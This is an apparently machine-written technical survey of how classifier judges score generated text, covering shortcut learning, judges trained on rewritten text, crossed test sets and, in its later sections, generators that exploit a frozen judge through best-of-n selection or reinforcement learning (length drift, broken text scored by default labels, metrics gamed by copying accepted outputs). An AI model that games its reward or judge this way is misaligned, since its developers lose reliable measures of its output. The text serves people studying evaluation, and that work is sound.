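In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) proposed separating style from content by masking style words. They trained a simple classifier on the style labels, collected the words with the largest weights, such as "horrible" and "marvelous", and masked them before comparing the content of the original and rewritten texts. Masking also made it easier for people to judge how well a rewrite preserved content. Agreement between raters rose from 0.173 to 0.297, which is still low on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

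This works for restaurant reviews labelled positive or negative, but Pang argues that it would fail on Dickens. "Oliver" would have a large weight and end up on the list of style words, so the comparison would miss a change from "Oliver" to "Karl". Pang suggests masking content words specific to one collection before training the style classifier. Software can find names, but someone still has to decide whether words like "flummox" and "horses" are style or content.

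The scores also vary between training runs of the same system. Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, trained several systems five times each on restaurant reviews. Style accuracy varied by up to 5 percentage points between runs, and BLEU by up to 8 points. Some published differences between systems were smaller than this variation.

Tikhonov and colleagues then showed how to manipulate both scores together. They replaced each output that the classifier rejected with a copy of the accepted output from the same batch that had the highest BLEU against the input. Style accuracy rose to 100% and BLEU stayed within its normal variation, even though many inputs were now paired with a rewrite of a different sentence. "What happens when text is optimised for the judge" covers systems that learn to exploit a classifier through training.

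Style accuracy can still be informative for systems that nobody has tuned to exploit it. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) found that it correlated moderately to well with human ratings. The classifier's confidence generally matched those ratings better than its yes-or-no verdicts did.

### Metrics that agree with people for the wrong reason

A metric can correlate well with human ratings because of a shortcut in the texts that people rated. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025; first titled *Mind the Style Gap*) examined measures of content preservation. Two common ones compare the rewrite with the original text, BLEU by exact word matches and BERTScore by the words' representations in a language model. Neither accounts for the changes the new style requires, so both should penalise a thorough rewrite even when it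 keeps the content. Yet on existing sets of system outputs, BERTScore had an average correlation of 0.69 with human ratings.

Pauli and colleagues suspected that the successful rewrites in those sets happened to stay close to the original wording, so they built a test set of 500 rewrites where this wasn't true. Each original had one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed close to the wording but introduced an error, such as a swapped or invented fact.

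| Measure of content preservation | Correlation with people, existing outputs | Correlation with people, new test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Prompted Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On existing outputs, BERTScore does better in the table than Llama 3, a language model that received the original, the rewrite and the requested style. But BERTScore is nearly useless on the new set, which exaggerates the problem by design, because the rewrite with the error is usually the one closer to the original. Someone evaluating systems that make few factual errors might see correlations more like those in the first column.

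This problem is not limited to trained classifiers, since it also affects BLEU, which has no training data from which to learn a shortcut. It arises whenever the texts used to validate a measure lack some combinations of features, as held-out sets do for domain judges. Comparing a domain judge with human raters can mislead in the same way if every on-topic text in the comparison also has the domain's format.

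### A shortcut depends on the category

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what category the label stands for. A feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data, but changing that feature alone would not change whether a text belongs to the category. The name "Oliver" is a shortcut if the label means Dickens's manner of writing, but it would be excellent evidence if the label meant extracts from *Oliver Twist*.

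Whether layout is a shortcut depends on how the categories are defined. *Babbar26 main × genre* (Bournonville, Levy and colleagues, 2026) sorts web pages into genres by their dominant structure. A page that exists to sell things but consists of a grid of products is a "List", whatever the products are. Layout therefore defines the category here, whereas it is a shortcut for a biomedical judge. Two sets of annotations agreed on 84.5% of pages at first, and on 97.1% after Bournonville and colleagues added rules for ambiguous cases and had the pages annotated again.

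In *Topic Modeling Genre* (2021), a study of French drama from the classical period and the Enlightenment, a classifier identified subgenres from topics alone with 70% to 87% accuracy. A play is a comedy or a tragedy partly because of what happens in it, so topic is legitimate evidence there, but it would be a shortcut for deciding whether a text is a news report or a blog post.

Under this strict definition, even medical vocabulary is a shortcut if the judge relies on it without regard to what the abstract is about. An abstract about heart disease in plain words is still biomedical, but such a judge would reject it and accept nonsense full of medical terms. Vocabulary therefore needs testing as well as format, although it is usually a more reliable guide to subject.

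The definition also assumes that someone can change one feature without changing the others. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that researchers dispute whether style and content can be separated. It adds that studies of style transfer usually treat style as a class, such as polite or formal, and overlook style imposed by outside requirements, such as a template or mandatory sections.

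Contracts often follow such templates. Suppose a language model rewrites a tenancy agreement as a chat between landlord and tenant, keeping every term. If the category is texts about the terms of a tenancy, the chat belongs, and a judge that rejects it for lacking numbered clauses is using a shortcut. If the category is documents drafted as contracts, the judge is right to reject it. If the category is binding agreements, the judge cannot decide from the wording or layout, because the answer depends on whether real people agreed to the terms.

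A recipe that names each ingredient only when the cook needs it is still a recipe, so an ingredient list is a shortcut for identifying one. Removing the lists from the training texts would leave other shortcuts. *Automatic Detection of Text Genre*, an early paper on the subject, notes that some English constructions without an object, such as "bake for twenty minutes", occur only in recipes. But "bake the pie for twenty minutes" is just as much a recipe. An evaluator who needs recipes that an app can turn into a shopping list could, however, reasonably make the ingredient list part of the definition.

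A poem set as prose is the hardest of these cases, because whether line breaks are a shortcut depends on the poem as well as the category. A sonnet without its line breaks keeps its rhyme and metre, so line breaks are a shortcut for the category of rhymed verse. In free verse, they may be the main difference between the poem and prose, so removing them could take the text out of the category. An evaluator who normalised line breaks before training a judge of free verse would delete legitimate evidence.

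## Training the judge on rewritten text

Even after an evaluator has decided that format is a shortcut for a category, format still predicts that category in the training data, so a judge can learn to use it. A language model can restate each training text in other words and another layout, whereas the rule-based normalisation that Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested leaves the phrasing unchanged. Some biomedical abstracts become chatty paragraphs and some economics abstracts gain clinical headings, which adds combinations of content and format that the original data lacked.

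No study appears to have trained a domain classifier on rewritten text and reported how its scores for generated text changed. The evidence for the method comes from experiments with related classifiers.

### Counterfactually edited data

The idea of training on rewritten text began with edits made by hand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little as possible. Each edited review has the opposite label from its original but keeps the film and most of the wording, so the film and the shared wording no longer predict the label. Classifiers trained only on the originals did badly on the edited reviews, while classifiers trained on both did well on both.

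Later results were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that natural language inference models trained on data of this kind generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data. Joshi and He (2022) suggested that this is because editors tend to make only a few kinds of change, so a classifier trained on their edits may not use other features that matter just as much.

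For a domain judge, the equivalent edit would turn a biomedical abstract into an economics one under the same headings. DoCoGen makes this kind of edit automatically. For example, it turned a complaint about a kitchen knife into one about an iPod. Rewriting also supplies missing combinations of subject and format, but it keeps the subject and changes the format. This is usually easier because a new subject requires new content. But Joshi and He's explanation suggests a similar risk, that a judge trained on two layouts may learn to ignore those two and still respond to a third.

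*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, describes studies that retrained models on counterfactual examples written by language models. It found relatively few such studies, because fine-tuning a large model is expensive and can make the model lose other abilities. Neither problem is serious for a judge that is the size of BERT and has only one task.

### The procedure

1. Split the original texts into a training set and a test set before rewriting anything.
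2. Choose at least two language models as rewriters and reserve one of them for testing.
3. Write prompts for several layouts, such as plain paragraphs, headed sections, bullet points, a letter, and questions with answers. Assign them to texts at random, with the same odds in both classes.
4. Rewrite the in-domain texts and the other texts with the same model and the same prompts.
5. Delete any remarks the rewriter has added, and check that each text still has its original meaning and label.
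6. Run a surface probe on the rewritten training set. If format or length still predicts the label, revise the prompts.
7. Train the judge, then test it on held-out texts rewritten by the reserved model.
8. Finish with a crossed test set, which pairs in-domain content with foreign format and foreign content with in-domain format.

### Why both classes need rewriting

A rewriter leaves traces of its own, and a classifier can detect them. In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, one language model reduced each of about 49,500 abstracts to bullet points, and two others expanded the points into new abstracts of about the original length. Although the new abstracts had nearly the same content as the originals, a BERT classifier told the two apart with 99.7% accuracy.

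If an evaluator rewrote only the biomedical abstracts, a judge could reach similar accuracy by detecting the rewriter. It might then accept most generated text on any subject, because that text also comes from a language model. Rewriting only the other class could instead make the judge reject generated text.

These traces are fairly consistent across subjects and models. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024) trained a classifier to detect paraphrased text. Its F1 was 0.94 on Reddit comments, 0.72 on film reviews and 0.67 on arXiv abstracts. They also trained a model to undo paraphrases written by three small language models, and it worked on paraphrases by GPT-4, which were not in its training data. The best of 100 reconstructions raised the overlap with the original, measured by BLEU, from 0.21 to 0.41.

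Rewriting one class can also make a test misleading. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine detectors of machine-written text on altered documents. When only the machine-written documents were paraphrased, the AUC of one detector, Binoculars, rose from 0.85 to 0.93. When the human documents were paraphrased as well, it fell to 0.81. Of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration, 39 seemed to improve when only the machine-written text was altered, and none improved significantly when both classes were.

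The same rewriter can treat the two classes differently. In the KAKENHI study, Claude declined to summarise about 200 abstracts on viruses and other subjects with possible military uses. These were only 0.4% of the total, but for a biomedical judge nearly all such losses would come from the in-domain class and would remove much of its virology. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini tends to tone down sensitive content when it paraphrases. An evaluator should therefore compare refusals, deletions and changes in length between the two classes. If a second model rewrites the refused texts, it should also rewrite a matching share of the other class.

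### Varying the layout

The C4 and FineWeb experiment in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* suggests that a rewriter given no layout instructions may keep much of the original layout. Rewriting everything as plain paragraphs would remove the layout cue from the training data, but it would also remove all headings and lists, so the judge's response to them in generated text would depend on its pretraining. Assigning layouts at random gives the judge examples of each format in both classes.

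One strong cue can also hide weaker ones. *SurfacePrint* (2026) describes a classifier that recognises language models by 97 features of typography and markup, six of which concern whitespace. A version trained on raw text can rely on the whitespace and underuse the other 91 features, so the researchers also trained a version with different whitespace handling. Similarly, a domain judge could still rely on a weaker cue after its builder removes the most obvious one. Rerunning the surface probe after each change helps to catch such cues.

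### Checking meaning and labels

The simplest check is to compare each rewrite with its original. Rivera Soto and colleagues kept only paraphrases whose similarity to the original was at least 0.7, measured by a model that represents sentence meaning as numbers. They also deleted remarks such as "note: I changed...", which would have revealed which texts were paraphrases. *PTEB* (2025), which tests text embeddings on paraphrases, first assesses the rewriters by having a language model score how closely their paraphrases match the originals in meaning, from 0 to 5.

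Similarity scores can miss a swapped fact, as Pauli and colleagues found with BERTScore. An abstract with a wrong dosage is still biomedical, so such errors need not harm a judge of broad subject matter. These errors matter more when the category is narrow, such as trials in children, because changing one word can move a text out of the category.

Borderline texts need new labels after they are rewritten. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), which used a language model to rewrite reviews in other styles, warns that the label of a middling review may change. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect whether a generated sentence in a story describes an injury to a character. People wrote examples to fool the classifier, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and human labellers labelled all the paraphrases afresh. The labellers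 judged 46% of the hand-written training examples to be injurious but only 21% of the paraphrases. Part of the drop comes from selection, because the researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier had accepted as harmless, but copying the old labels would still have put many errors into the training data.

The *Shortcut Maze* study also described rewriting whole datasets as impractically slow. Speed is less of an obstacle now. The KAKENHI researchers generated 98,962 abstracts with two models on their own hardware, and a domain judge may need only a few thousand training texts.

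### Keeping versions together and changing the rewriter

An evaluator should keep all versions of a text on the same side of the train/test split, as the KAKENHI study did, so that the judge cannot classify a test text by matching it to another version in the training data. Suppose each text has an original and three rewrites, and an evaluator assigns each version independently, with an 80% chance of it going to training. The probability that the other three versions of a test text also land in the test set is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so about 99.2% of test texts would have at least one other version in training. The evaluator can avoid this by splitting the originals first and then putting each rewrite on the same side as its source.

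The reserved rewriter guards against a different problem, which is that the judge may become familiar with the rewriters used in its training. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports tests of three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and Longformer, as detectors of paraphrased text. Each was best at detecting its own paraphrases, with F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.86. On paraphrases by the other models, they typically did about as well as a much simpler classifier.

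The choice of rewriter can change a result even when nobody trains on the rewrites. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tested whether models could pick out passages from books among paraphrases of them, as a sign that the books were in their training data. GPT-4o's AUC was 0.74 when Claude wrote the paraphrases, 0.81 with Qwen and 0.85 with Gemma. The conclusion held with all three, but an 11-point range is larger than many differences between systems. Testing a domain judge with only one rewriter would hide this variation.

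### How much rewriting removes

Classifiers that identify which model wrote a text are a hard test of rewriting. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*) gave the same prompts to five chat models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They repeated the experiment with four base models, where chance was 25%. These models had no instruction tuning and continued passages of web text.

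GPT-4o mini then rewrote the texts, and Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on the rewritten versions.

| Version of the texts | Five chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Paraphrasing removed little of the evidence that identified the chat models and more of the evidence that identified the base models. Several features distinguished the chat models. A classifier given the markdown elements with all other text masked was 73.1% accurate, and one given only the words, in random order, was 88.9% accurate. Paraphrasing changes the word choice but keeps most of the content. Accuracy stayed well above chance even on one-paragraph summaries, so the models probably also differ in what their answers cover.

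*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) seems to contradict this. A word-based classifier identified which of seven models had written a passage on financial risk with 98.7% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% when another model paraphrased the passages, and to 29.0% when that model rewrote them in the style of company filings. A transformer classifier fell to 9.4% on the restyled passages, below the 14.3% expected by chance. But both classifiers had trained only on the original passages. Armstrong ran a fairer comparison with a third classifier, based on sequences of characters.

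| Rewriting method | Trained on originals only | This method included in training | Only the other methods included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and back | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Change of style | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Rewriting to hide the source | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Armstrong's accuracy on paraphrases rose from 51.0% to 99.8% once the training data included paraphrases. Retraining is enough to explain why Sun and colleagues' figures stayed high while Armstrong's headline figures fell. Rewriting removes the cues a classifier learned from the originals, but a retrained classifier can find others that survived. Armstrong does not report whether all versions of a passage stayed on the same side of the train-test split, so the figures near 100% may be somewhat inflated. Sun and colleagues' 91.4% is probably a safer guide to how much survives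 rewriting.

The 83.4% result on an unfamiliar change of style is a reason to test the judge on rewrites unlike those in its training data. Transfer among the other three methods was almost perfect, so a test using only those would not have revealed the weakness.

Armstrong also reports that a classifier still separated generated text from human text after every kind of rewriting, with an AUC above 0.9999. We can learn little from this about what survives rewriting, because Armstrong rewrote only the generated passages, and traces of the rewriter may have helped the classifier identify them. The two classes also differed from the start, since the generated passages were summaries and the human ones were extracts from company filings. Shill and Nandi paraphrased both classes in a small test, and the AUC of one detector fell from 0.95 to 0.81.

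Much of a text survives rewriting, which helps a domain judge because the judge needs the subject to be preserved. But evidence of the source may survive too, for example in what a website's authors usually mention, so rewriting cannot replace collecting each class from several sources. Reducing each text to bullet points and expanding them again, as in the KAKENHI study, probably removes more evidence of the source than paraphrasing does, but also loses some detail.

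### Rewriting only the training texts

The simplest design trains the judge only on rewrites and has it score the generated text unchanged. The evaluator does the rewriting once, before training, so scoring stays fast.

The disadvantage is that the judge's training data contains no original texts. Armstrong's classifiers did badly when trained on originals and tested on rewrites, and a judge trained on rewrites might similarly do badly on originals. Generated text may be less of a problem than human text, because its wording is often closer to the rewriter's. An evaluator can check this by testing the judge on both original and rewritten human texts. The test should include texts that lack the usual pairing of content and format, since a judge could do well on ordinary originals by using either content or format.

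### Rewriting the generated text before scoring

An evaluator can also pass the generated texts through the rewriter that produced the training data. The judge then scores texts in the same style it was trained on, so an unusual layout in the generated text is less likely to cause a misclassification. But this makes the score depend on the rewriter as well as the generator.

A rewriter may turn a muddled paragraph that mentions kidneys into a clear one about kidney disease, which would raise the generator's score. It may also make the text vaguer, as GPT-4o mini does with sensitive content, so that a clinical description is no longer recognisable. If the rewriter refuses a text, that text has no score, and leaving it out changes the average.

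In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to restructure 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information, then scored both versions with three existing classifiers of educational quality. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average scores rose from 1.19 to 1.49, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. They examined 26 subject categories with one of the classifiers, and the average rose in all of them. Some pages may have become more educational because the rewriting made them clearer. These classifiers had not trained on rewritten text. A judge that had might react less to the style, but it would still give the generator higher scores for any problems the rewriter fixed.

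Rewriting can also affect the two classes unequally. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) had a language model rewrite texts before a BERT classifier labelled them. In a test on toxic language, the method helped only with non-toxic texts. In sentiment classification, it corrected many more errors than it caused on positive and neutral texts, but on negative texts it caused slightly more than it corrected. An imbalance like this would change a domain score even if overall accuracy improved.

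Shill and Nandi found a larger loss when they averaged a detector's scores over five paraphrases of each document. The gap between the average scores of machine and human text shrank from 4.80 to 1.18. However, their detector relied on evidence of authorship, which paraphrasing overwrites, so a judge of subject matter should lose less.

A related method changes only the shortcut. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, produce a version of each text for every value of the shortcut, such as one with headings and one without, and average the classifier's predictions. They assume that content and shortcut vary independently within each class. Applied to a domain judge, their result is

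log-odds for the text in format s = log-odds from content alone + λ(s)

λ(s) = log(share of in-domain training texts with format s / share of other training texts with format s)

Suppose that 90% of in-domain training texts have headings and 10% of the others do. A text whose content alone implies a probability of 0.80 would get 0.97 with headings and 0.31 without, for an average of 0.64. The average is too low, but it no longer depends on the text's original format. Averaging also ranks texts in the same order as content alone would, so it does not lower AUC. It would make a domain score that uses the mean probability less accurate, because it changes the probabilities themselves.

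In tests on two classification tasks with six language models, a version of the method that chooses how to weight the predictions often came close to training on balanced data. But the formula requires every format to occur in both classes. If every biomedical training text has headings, λ for texts without headings is the logarithm of zero, and the result no longer holds. The method is therefore better suited to a cue that sometimes fails than to a nearly perfect one.

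Rewriting generated text is probably more useful as a check than as a routine step. If rewriting changes the domain score a lot, either the judge is responding to format or the rewriter has altered the content. Reading both versions of some texts should show which.

### Adding rewrites to the originals

The third design keeps the originals in the training set and adds rewrites of both classes. The judge then learns from real human prose as well as the rewriter's, but the originals still contain the shortcut.

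Suppose that headings predict the label perfectly in the originals, and that each original has r rewrites, half of them with headings regardless of class. A rule based on headings is then right on this share of the training texts:

(1 + r/2) / (1 + r)

The share is 75% with one rewrite per original, 62.5% with three, and 55% with nine. The cue becomes weaker but never disappears, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found with artificial data that a network can rely too much on a weak cue that is easy to extract.

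Assigning layouts to the rewrites at random is safer than giving each original one rewrite in the opposite format. The opposite-format method makes headings equally common in both classes, but they still indicate a biomedical subject among the originals and a non-biomedical one among the rewrites. A judge that could detect the rewriter's prose could combine the two cues and predict every label. Generated text often resembles the rewriter's prose, so headings might make such a judge less likely to label it biomedical. Normalising the originals also weakens the cue that remains in them.

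Ziegler and colleagues come closest to comparing a judge before and after rewrites were added to its training data, though their classifier judged whether generated text was injurious, not what subject it covered. They added the hand-written examples and then the paraphrases, removing an equal number of original texts each time to keep the total at 166,210. On ordinary generated text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences both before and after the additions. The share of harmless sentences it wrongly rejected rose from 25.5% to 27.8%.

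Training on the paraphrases did little harm to performance on ordinary text. The figures cannot show a benefit, because the original classifier had hardly any misses, and the study did not measure whether it relied on format. A similar experiment on a domain judge would need generated texts that are off-topic but in the domain's format, because a judge that relies on format would misclassify them.

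### The crossed test set

A judge trained on rewritten text may have lower held-out accuracy than one trained on originals, because it can no longer use a cue that works on ordinary texts. A crossed test set can show whether the drop in accuracy was worthwhile. The table gives the acceptance rates of the two invented judges from "How a format cue raises the score: a worked calculation", one that relies on format and one that does not.

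| Test texts | Judge that uses format | Judge that ignores format |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain content, in-domain format | 98% | 90% |
| In-domain content, foreign format | 40% | 90% |
| Foreign content, in-domain format | 70% | 8% |
| Foreign content, foreign format | 2% | 8% |

The two middle rows are the crossed test set. With equal numbers of each kind, the judge that uses format classifies 35% of the crossed texts correctly, and the judge that ignores format classifies 91% correctly. On ordinary held-out texts, they score 98% and 91%. Liu and colleagues tested style classifiers in a similar way, using fully shared passages.

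Some crossed texts already exist, such as patients' forum posts about their treatment and abstracts from management journals that require headings. Others have to be made by rewriting, preferably with the reserved model or by hand. The foreign texts should include some with medical vocabulary, such as an economics paper on hospital prices, because a judge that ignores format may still rely on vocabulary.

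People should check the content of the crossed texts before the judge scores them. Otherwise, a low score could mean that either the judge or the rewriter failed. Popp and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with their style judge.

If a judge fails the crossed test despite balanced training data, longer training may help. Liu and colleagues tracked how well a simple program could match passages by content using their classifiers' internal activity. All the classifiers began with similarly high scores. By the twentieth pass through the training data, the score had fallen below 0.2 for the classifier trained on fully shared content but was still above 0.8 for the one trained without any. The decline was gradual, so a judge may keep encoding format for some time after format stops being useful.

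The crossed test set also gives the error rates needed to correct scores within each format group, as Lee and colleagues suggest for features such as length. Among test texts in the domain's format, the judge that uses format accepts 98% of those on topic and 70% of those off topic. It accepts 78.4% of generator A's texts in that format, so the corrected share of on-topic texts is (0.784 − 0.70) / (0.98 − 0.70) = 30%, which is the true value.

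However, the correction is sensitive to errors in the measured acceptance rate. With 100 test texts, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and with 400 texts about 4.5. If the evaluator measured 73% instead of 70%, the corrected share would fall from 30% to 22%. For the judge that ignores format, whose rate is 8%, the same 3-point error would lower the corrected share only to 27%. Retraining the judge, where possible, is usually better than correcting the scores of one that relies on format.

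## What happens when text is optimised for the judge

A crossed test set measures a judge's errors on texts that people chose in advance. Developers can also use a judge to pick the best of several generated texts, or as the reward when they train a generator. Both uses favour texts that the judge scores highly, so texts that it wrongly scores highly can make up a much larger share of the results than of ordinary output.

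Suppose that 1% of a generator's output is off-topic text that the judge scores above every on-topic text. In a random sample, these errors raise the domain score by at most one percentage point. If the developer instead generates n texts for each request and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping an error is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 10% for n = 10, 63% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 500.

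Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a generator's weights to make highly rewarded texts more likely, has a similar effect. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best generator under that penalty satisfies

new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the judge's score for text y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the errors score 1.0 and all other texts score 0.8, a β of 0.05 raises the share of errors from 1% to 36%, and a β of 0.02 raises it to 99.6%. Both scores are above the usual acceptance threshold of 0.5, so a test that only counted accepted texts would not reveal the difference that training exploits.

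*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a real example from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model supplies the reward. Before training, the researchers ranked the student's answers by reward and divided them into ten groups. In one setting, answers with higher rewards were more often correct. In another, even the group with the highest rewards was almost never correct, and its answers were unusually long and repetitive, so training on those rewards would favour such answers from the start.

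### Internal and external classifiers

Because of this problem, papers on controlled generation, which steers a model towards an attribute such as positive sentiment, often report scores from two classifiers. The internal classifier steers the generation, and the external one only scores the result. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) explains that high accuracy on the internal classifier is expected because the method samples from it. The method hides one word at a time, has BERT propose a replacement, and accepts or rejects the proposal based on a combined score for fluency and sentiment.

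They compared it with PPLM, an earlier method that steers with a different classifier. The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled with the requested sentiment.

| Length in tokens | Mix and Match, internal | Mix and Match, external | PPLM, internal | PPLM, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94.3 | 65.1 | 71.7 | 58.0 |
| 20 | 96.3 | 65.9 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| 50 | 93.8 | 68.6 | 73.6 | 60.7 |

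Mix and Match leads by 20 to 23 points on the internal classifier but by only 7 to 8 on the external one. Its scores are 25 to 30 points lower on the external classifier. PPLM's scores are also lower there, by 13 to 17 points, although neither classifier steered it. About half of the drop for Mix and Match therefore probably comes from a general difference between the classifiers, and the rest from steering. Even the external scores may be too high, because both classifiers were trained on Yelp reviews and could share some errors.

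In another experiment, they changed how much agency a character has, for example by turning "Pam wanted to have a special cake" into "Pam decides to have a special cake". They measured agency with a trained classifier and with a list of verbs. When the classifier steered the rewriting, 96.5% of the sentences passed the classifier and 69.0% passed the verb list. When the verb list steered it, 86.0% passed the verb list and only 23.1% passed the classifier. A reader who saw only the steering measure would think both systems worked well.

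### Default predictions on broken text

An external classifier can also mislead, as Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, found with restaurant reviews. Their systems write reviews with a requested sentiment, author's gender, cuisine and tense. An encoder turns each training review into a list of numbers, called a code, and small internal classifiers predict the four attributes from it. The generator learns to reproduce the review from the code. To write a new review, it needs a code for the requested attributes, and Bing and Shao compared three ways of getting one:

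1. Classifier inversion adjusts a code in 50 steps so that the internal classifiers predict the requested attributes.
2. Reference encoding takes the code of one real review that has those attributes.
3. The label prior is a small network that predicts the average code of reviews with those attributes.

An official set of external classifiers then scored the generated reviews. Cuisine has five values and the other three attributes have two each, so guessing gives an average accuracy of (50 + 50 + 20 + 50) / 4 = 42.5%. For combinations of attributes that occurred in training, inversion reached 43.0% with GPT-2 and 41.5% with a version of Llama 3.2, while the prior reached 67.7% and 81.7%.

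Inversion produced codes that satisfied the internal classifiers but were three to seven times as far from the codes of real reviews as those from the other two methods. The generator had never trained on such codes, and it repeated words in loops or wrote text unrelated to restaurants. Adding a penalty for moving away from real codes raised accuracy to 57.5% and 52.9%, still well below the prior.

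The misleading result came from testing on the one combination that Bing and Shao had kept out of training: a man's negative review of an American restaurant, written in the present tense. Here inversion with Llama 3.2 averaged 64.2% over five training runs, compared with 41.3% on the other 39 combinations, even though the text was still broken. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, was 1,181, compared with 43 for reference encoding.

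Bing and Shao trace the high score to the official classifiers' default predictions. On broken text, these classifiers tended to predict "negative", "male", "present tense" and a non-American cuisine. Three of these four defaults matched the request. Always predicting the same four labels would score 42.5% on a test with every combination in equal numbers, but 75% on this one.

They consider a second test, which holds out half of the 40 combinations, to be free of this artefact. However, inversion with Llama 3.2 scored 34.5% on the half used in training and 50.8% on the held-out half. The two average 42.6%, almost exactly chance, as one would expect if the default answers happened to fit the held-out half better. The prior scored 69.5% on the held-out half, so its 19-point lead over inversion may understate its advantage.

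In a simpler experiment, with sentiment as the only attribute, one external classifier's predictions matched the requested sentiment on 91.6% of the inverted texts, and another's matched on exactly 50.0%. Bing and Shao attribute the 91.6% to a default prediction of "positive", but that classifier was right on 83% of the texts meant to be negative, and a constant "positive" would have been wrong on all of them. The broken text probably kept some trace of the requested sentiment that only that classifier could detect. The classifier that scored 50.0% is more likely to have predicted the same label for every text.

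As a further check, Bing and Shao had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 rate 20 GPT-2 reviews from each method. It gave one point each for the right sentiment, cuisine and tense, and also rated fluency.

| Source of the code | Attributes matched, out of 3 | Fluent reviews, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Label prior | 2.45 | 20 |
| Reference encoding | 1.90 | 16 |
| Classifier inversion | 0.80 | 0 |

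Guessing would match about 1.2 attributes. Inversion scored below that because Claude could decide that a text had no cuisine, while the official classifiers had to choose one. The sample is small, but the difference between 20 fluent reviews and none is clear.

A domain judge with two categories has the same weakness. It must label a string of repeated words as either biomedical or not, and if it defaults to "biomedical", a generator that breaks down into repetition will gain points. An evaluator can check for this by scoring some shuffled and repetitive texts before using the judge.

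### Retraining the judge alongside the generator

A frozen judge stays fixed during training, so the generator can move away from the texts on which the judge was accurate, much as inversion moved away from real codes. The alternative is to keep training the judge on the generator's latest output, with real texts as the contrasting class.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared a frozen judge with one that was repeatedly retrained, where the judge used only a text's length and its mix of five topics. With the frozen judge, the generated texts drifted away from the human ones in length. The distance between the two length distributions was 0.46 and 0.48 in the two settings tested, compared with 0.09 and 0.07 with the retrained judge. By the end, the frozen judge's AUC had fallen below 0.1 in both settings, meaning it nearly always scored generated texts higher than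 human ones. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 training steps against a frozen judge, while training with an updated judge stayed stable for thousands of steps.

These experiments show a generator exploiting length, a format cue that can mislead a domain judge. Bou and colleagues studied a failure in subject matter rather than format. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), trains a generator and a judge together. It produced the biomedical abstracts described in "Scoring generated text with a classifier trained on real text".

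The generator was Qwen3-8B, an open language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The judge was the larger Qwen3-14B, which saw one abstract at a time, without the reasoning, and estimated the probability D that it was real. Each training step worked as follows:

1. The generator writes eight abstracts in response to each copy of the same general instruction.
2. An abstract's reward is D, or zero if the output does not follow the required answer format.
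3. The method subtracts the mean reward of the eight from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. Training makes abstracts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.
4. The judge trains on the new abstracts, labelled as generated, and on real biomedical abstracts.

Bou and colleagues also used an update gate to stop the judge from becoming too strong too soon. After a warm-up period, they skipped the judge's training whenever its recent average accuracy exceeded 75%, but never for more than 50 steps in a row. If the judge could easily recognise every generated abstract, its scores would be little help in telling which ones were closer to real abstracts.

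For comparison, they trained the same generator against a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku saw one real and one generated abstract and had to pick the real one. Its prompt stated that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical. The generator's reward was 1 when Haiku chose the generated abstract and 0 otherwise.

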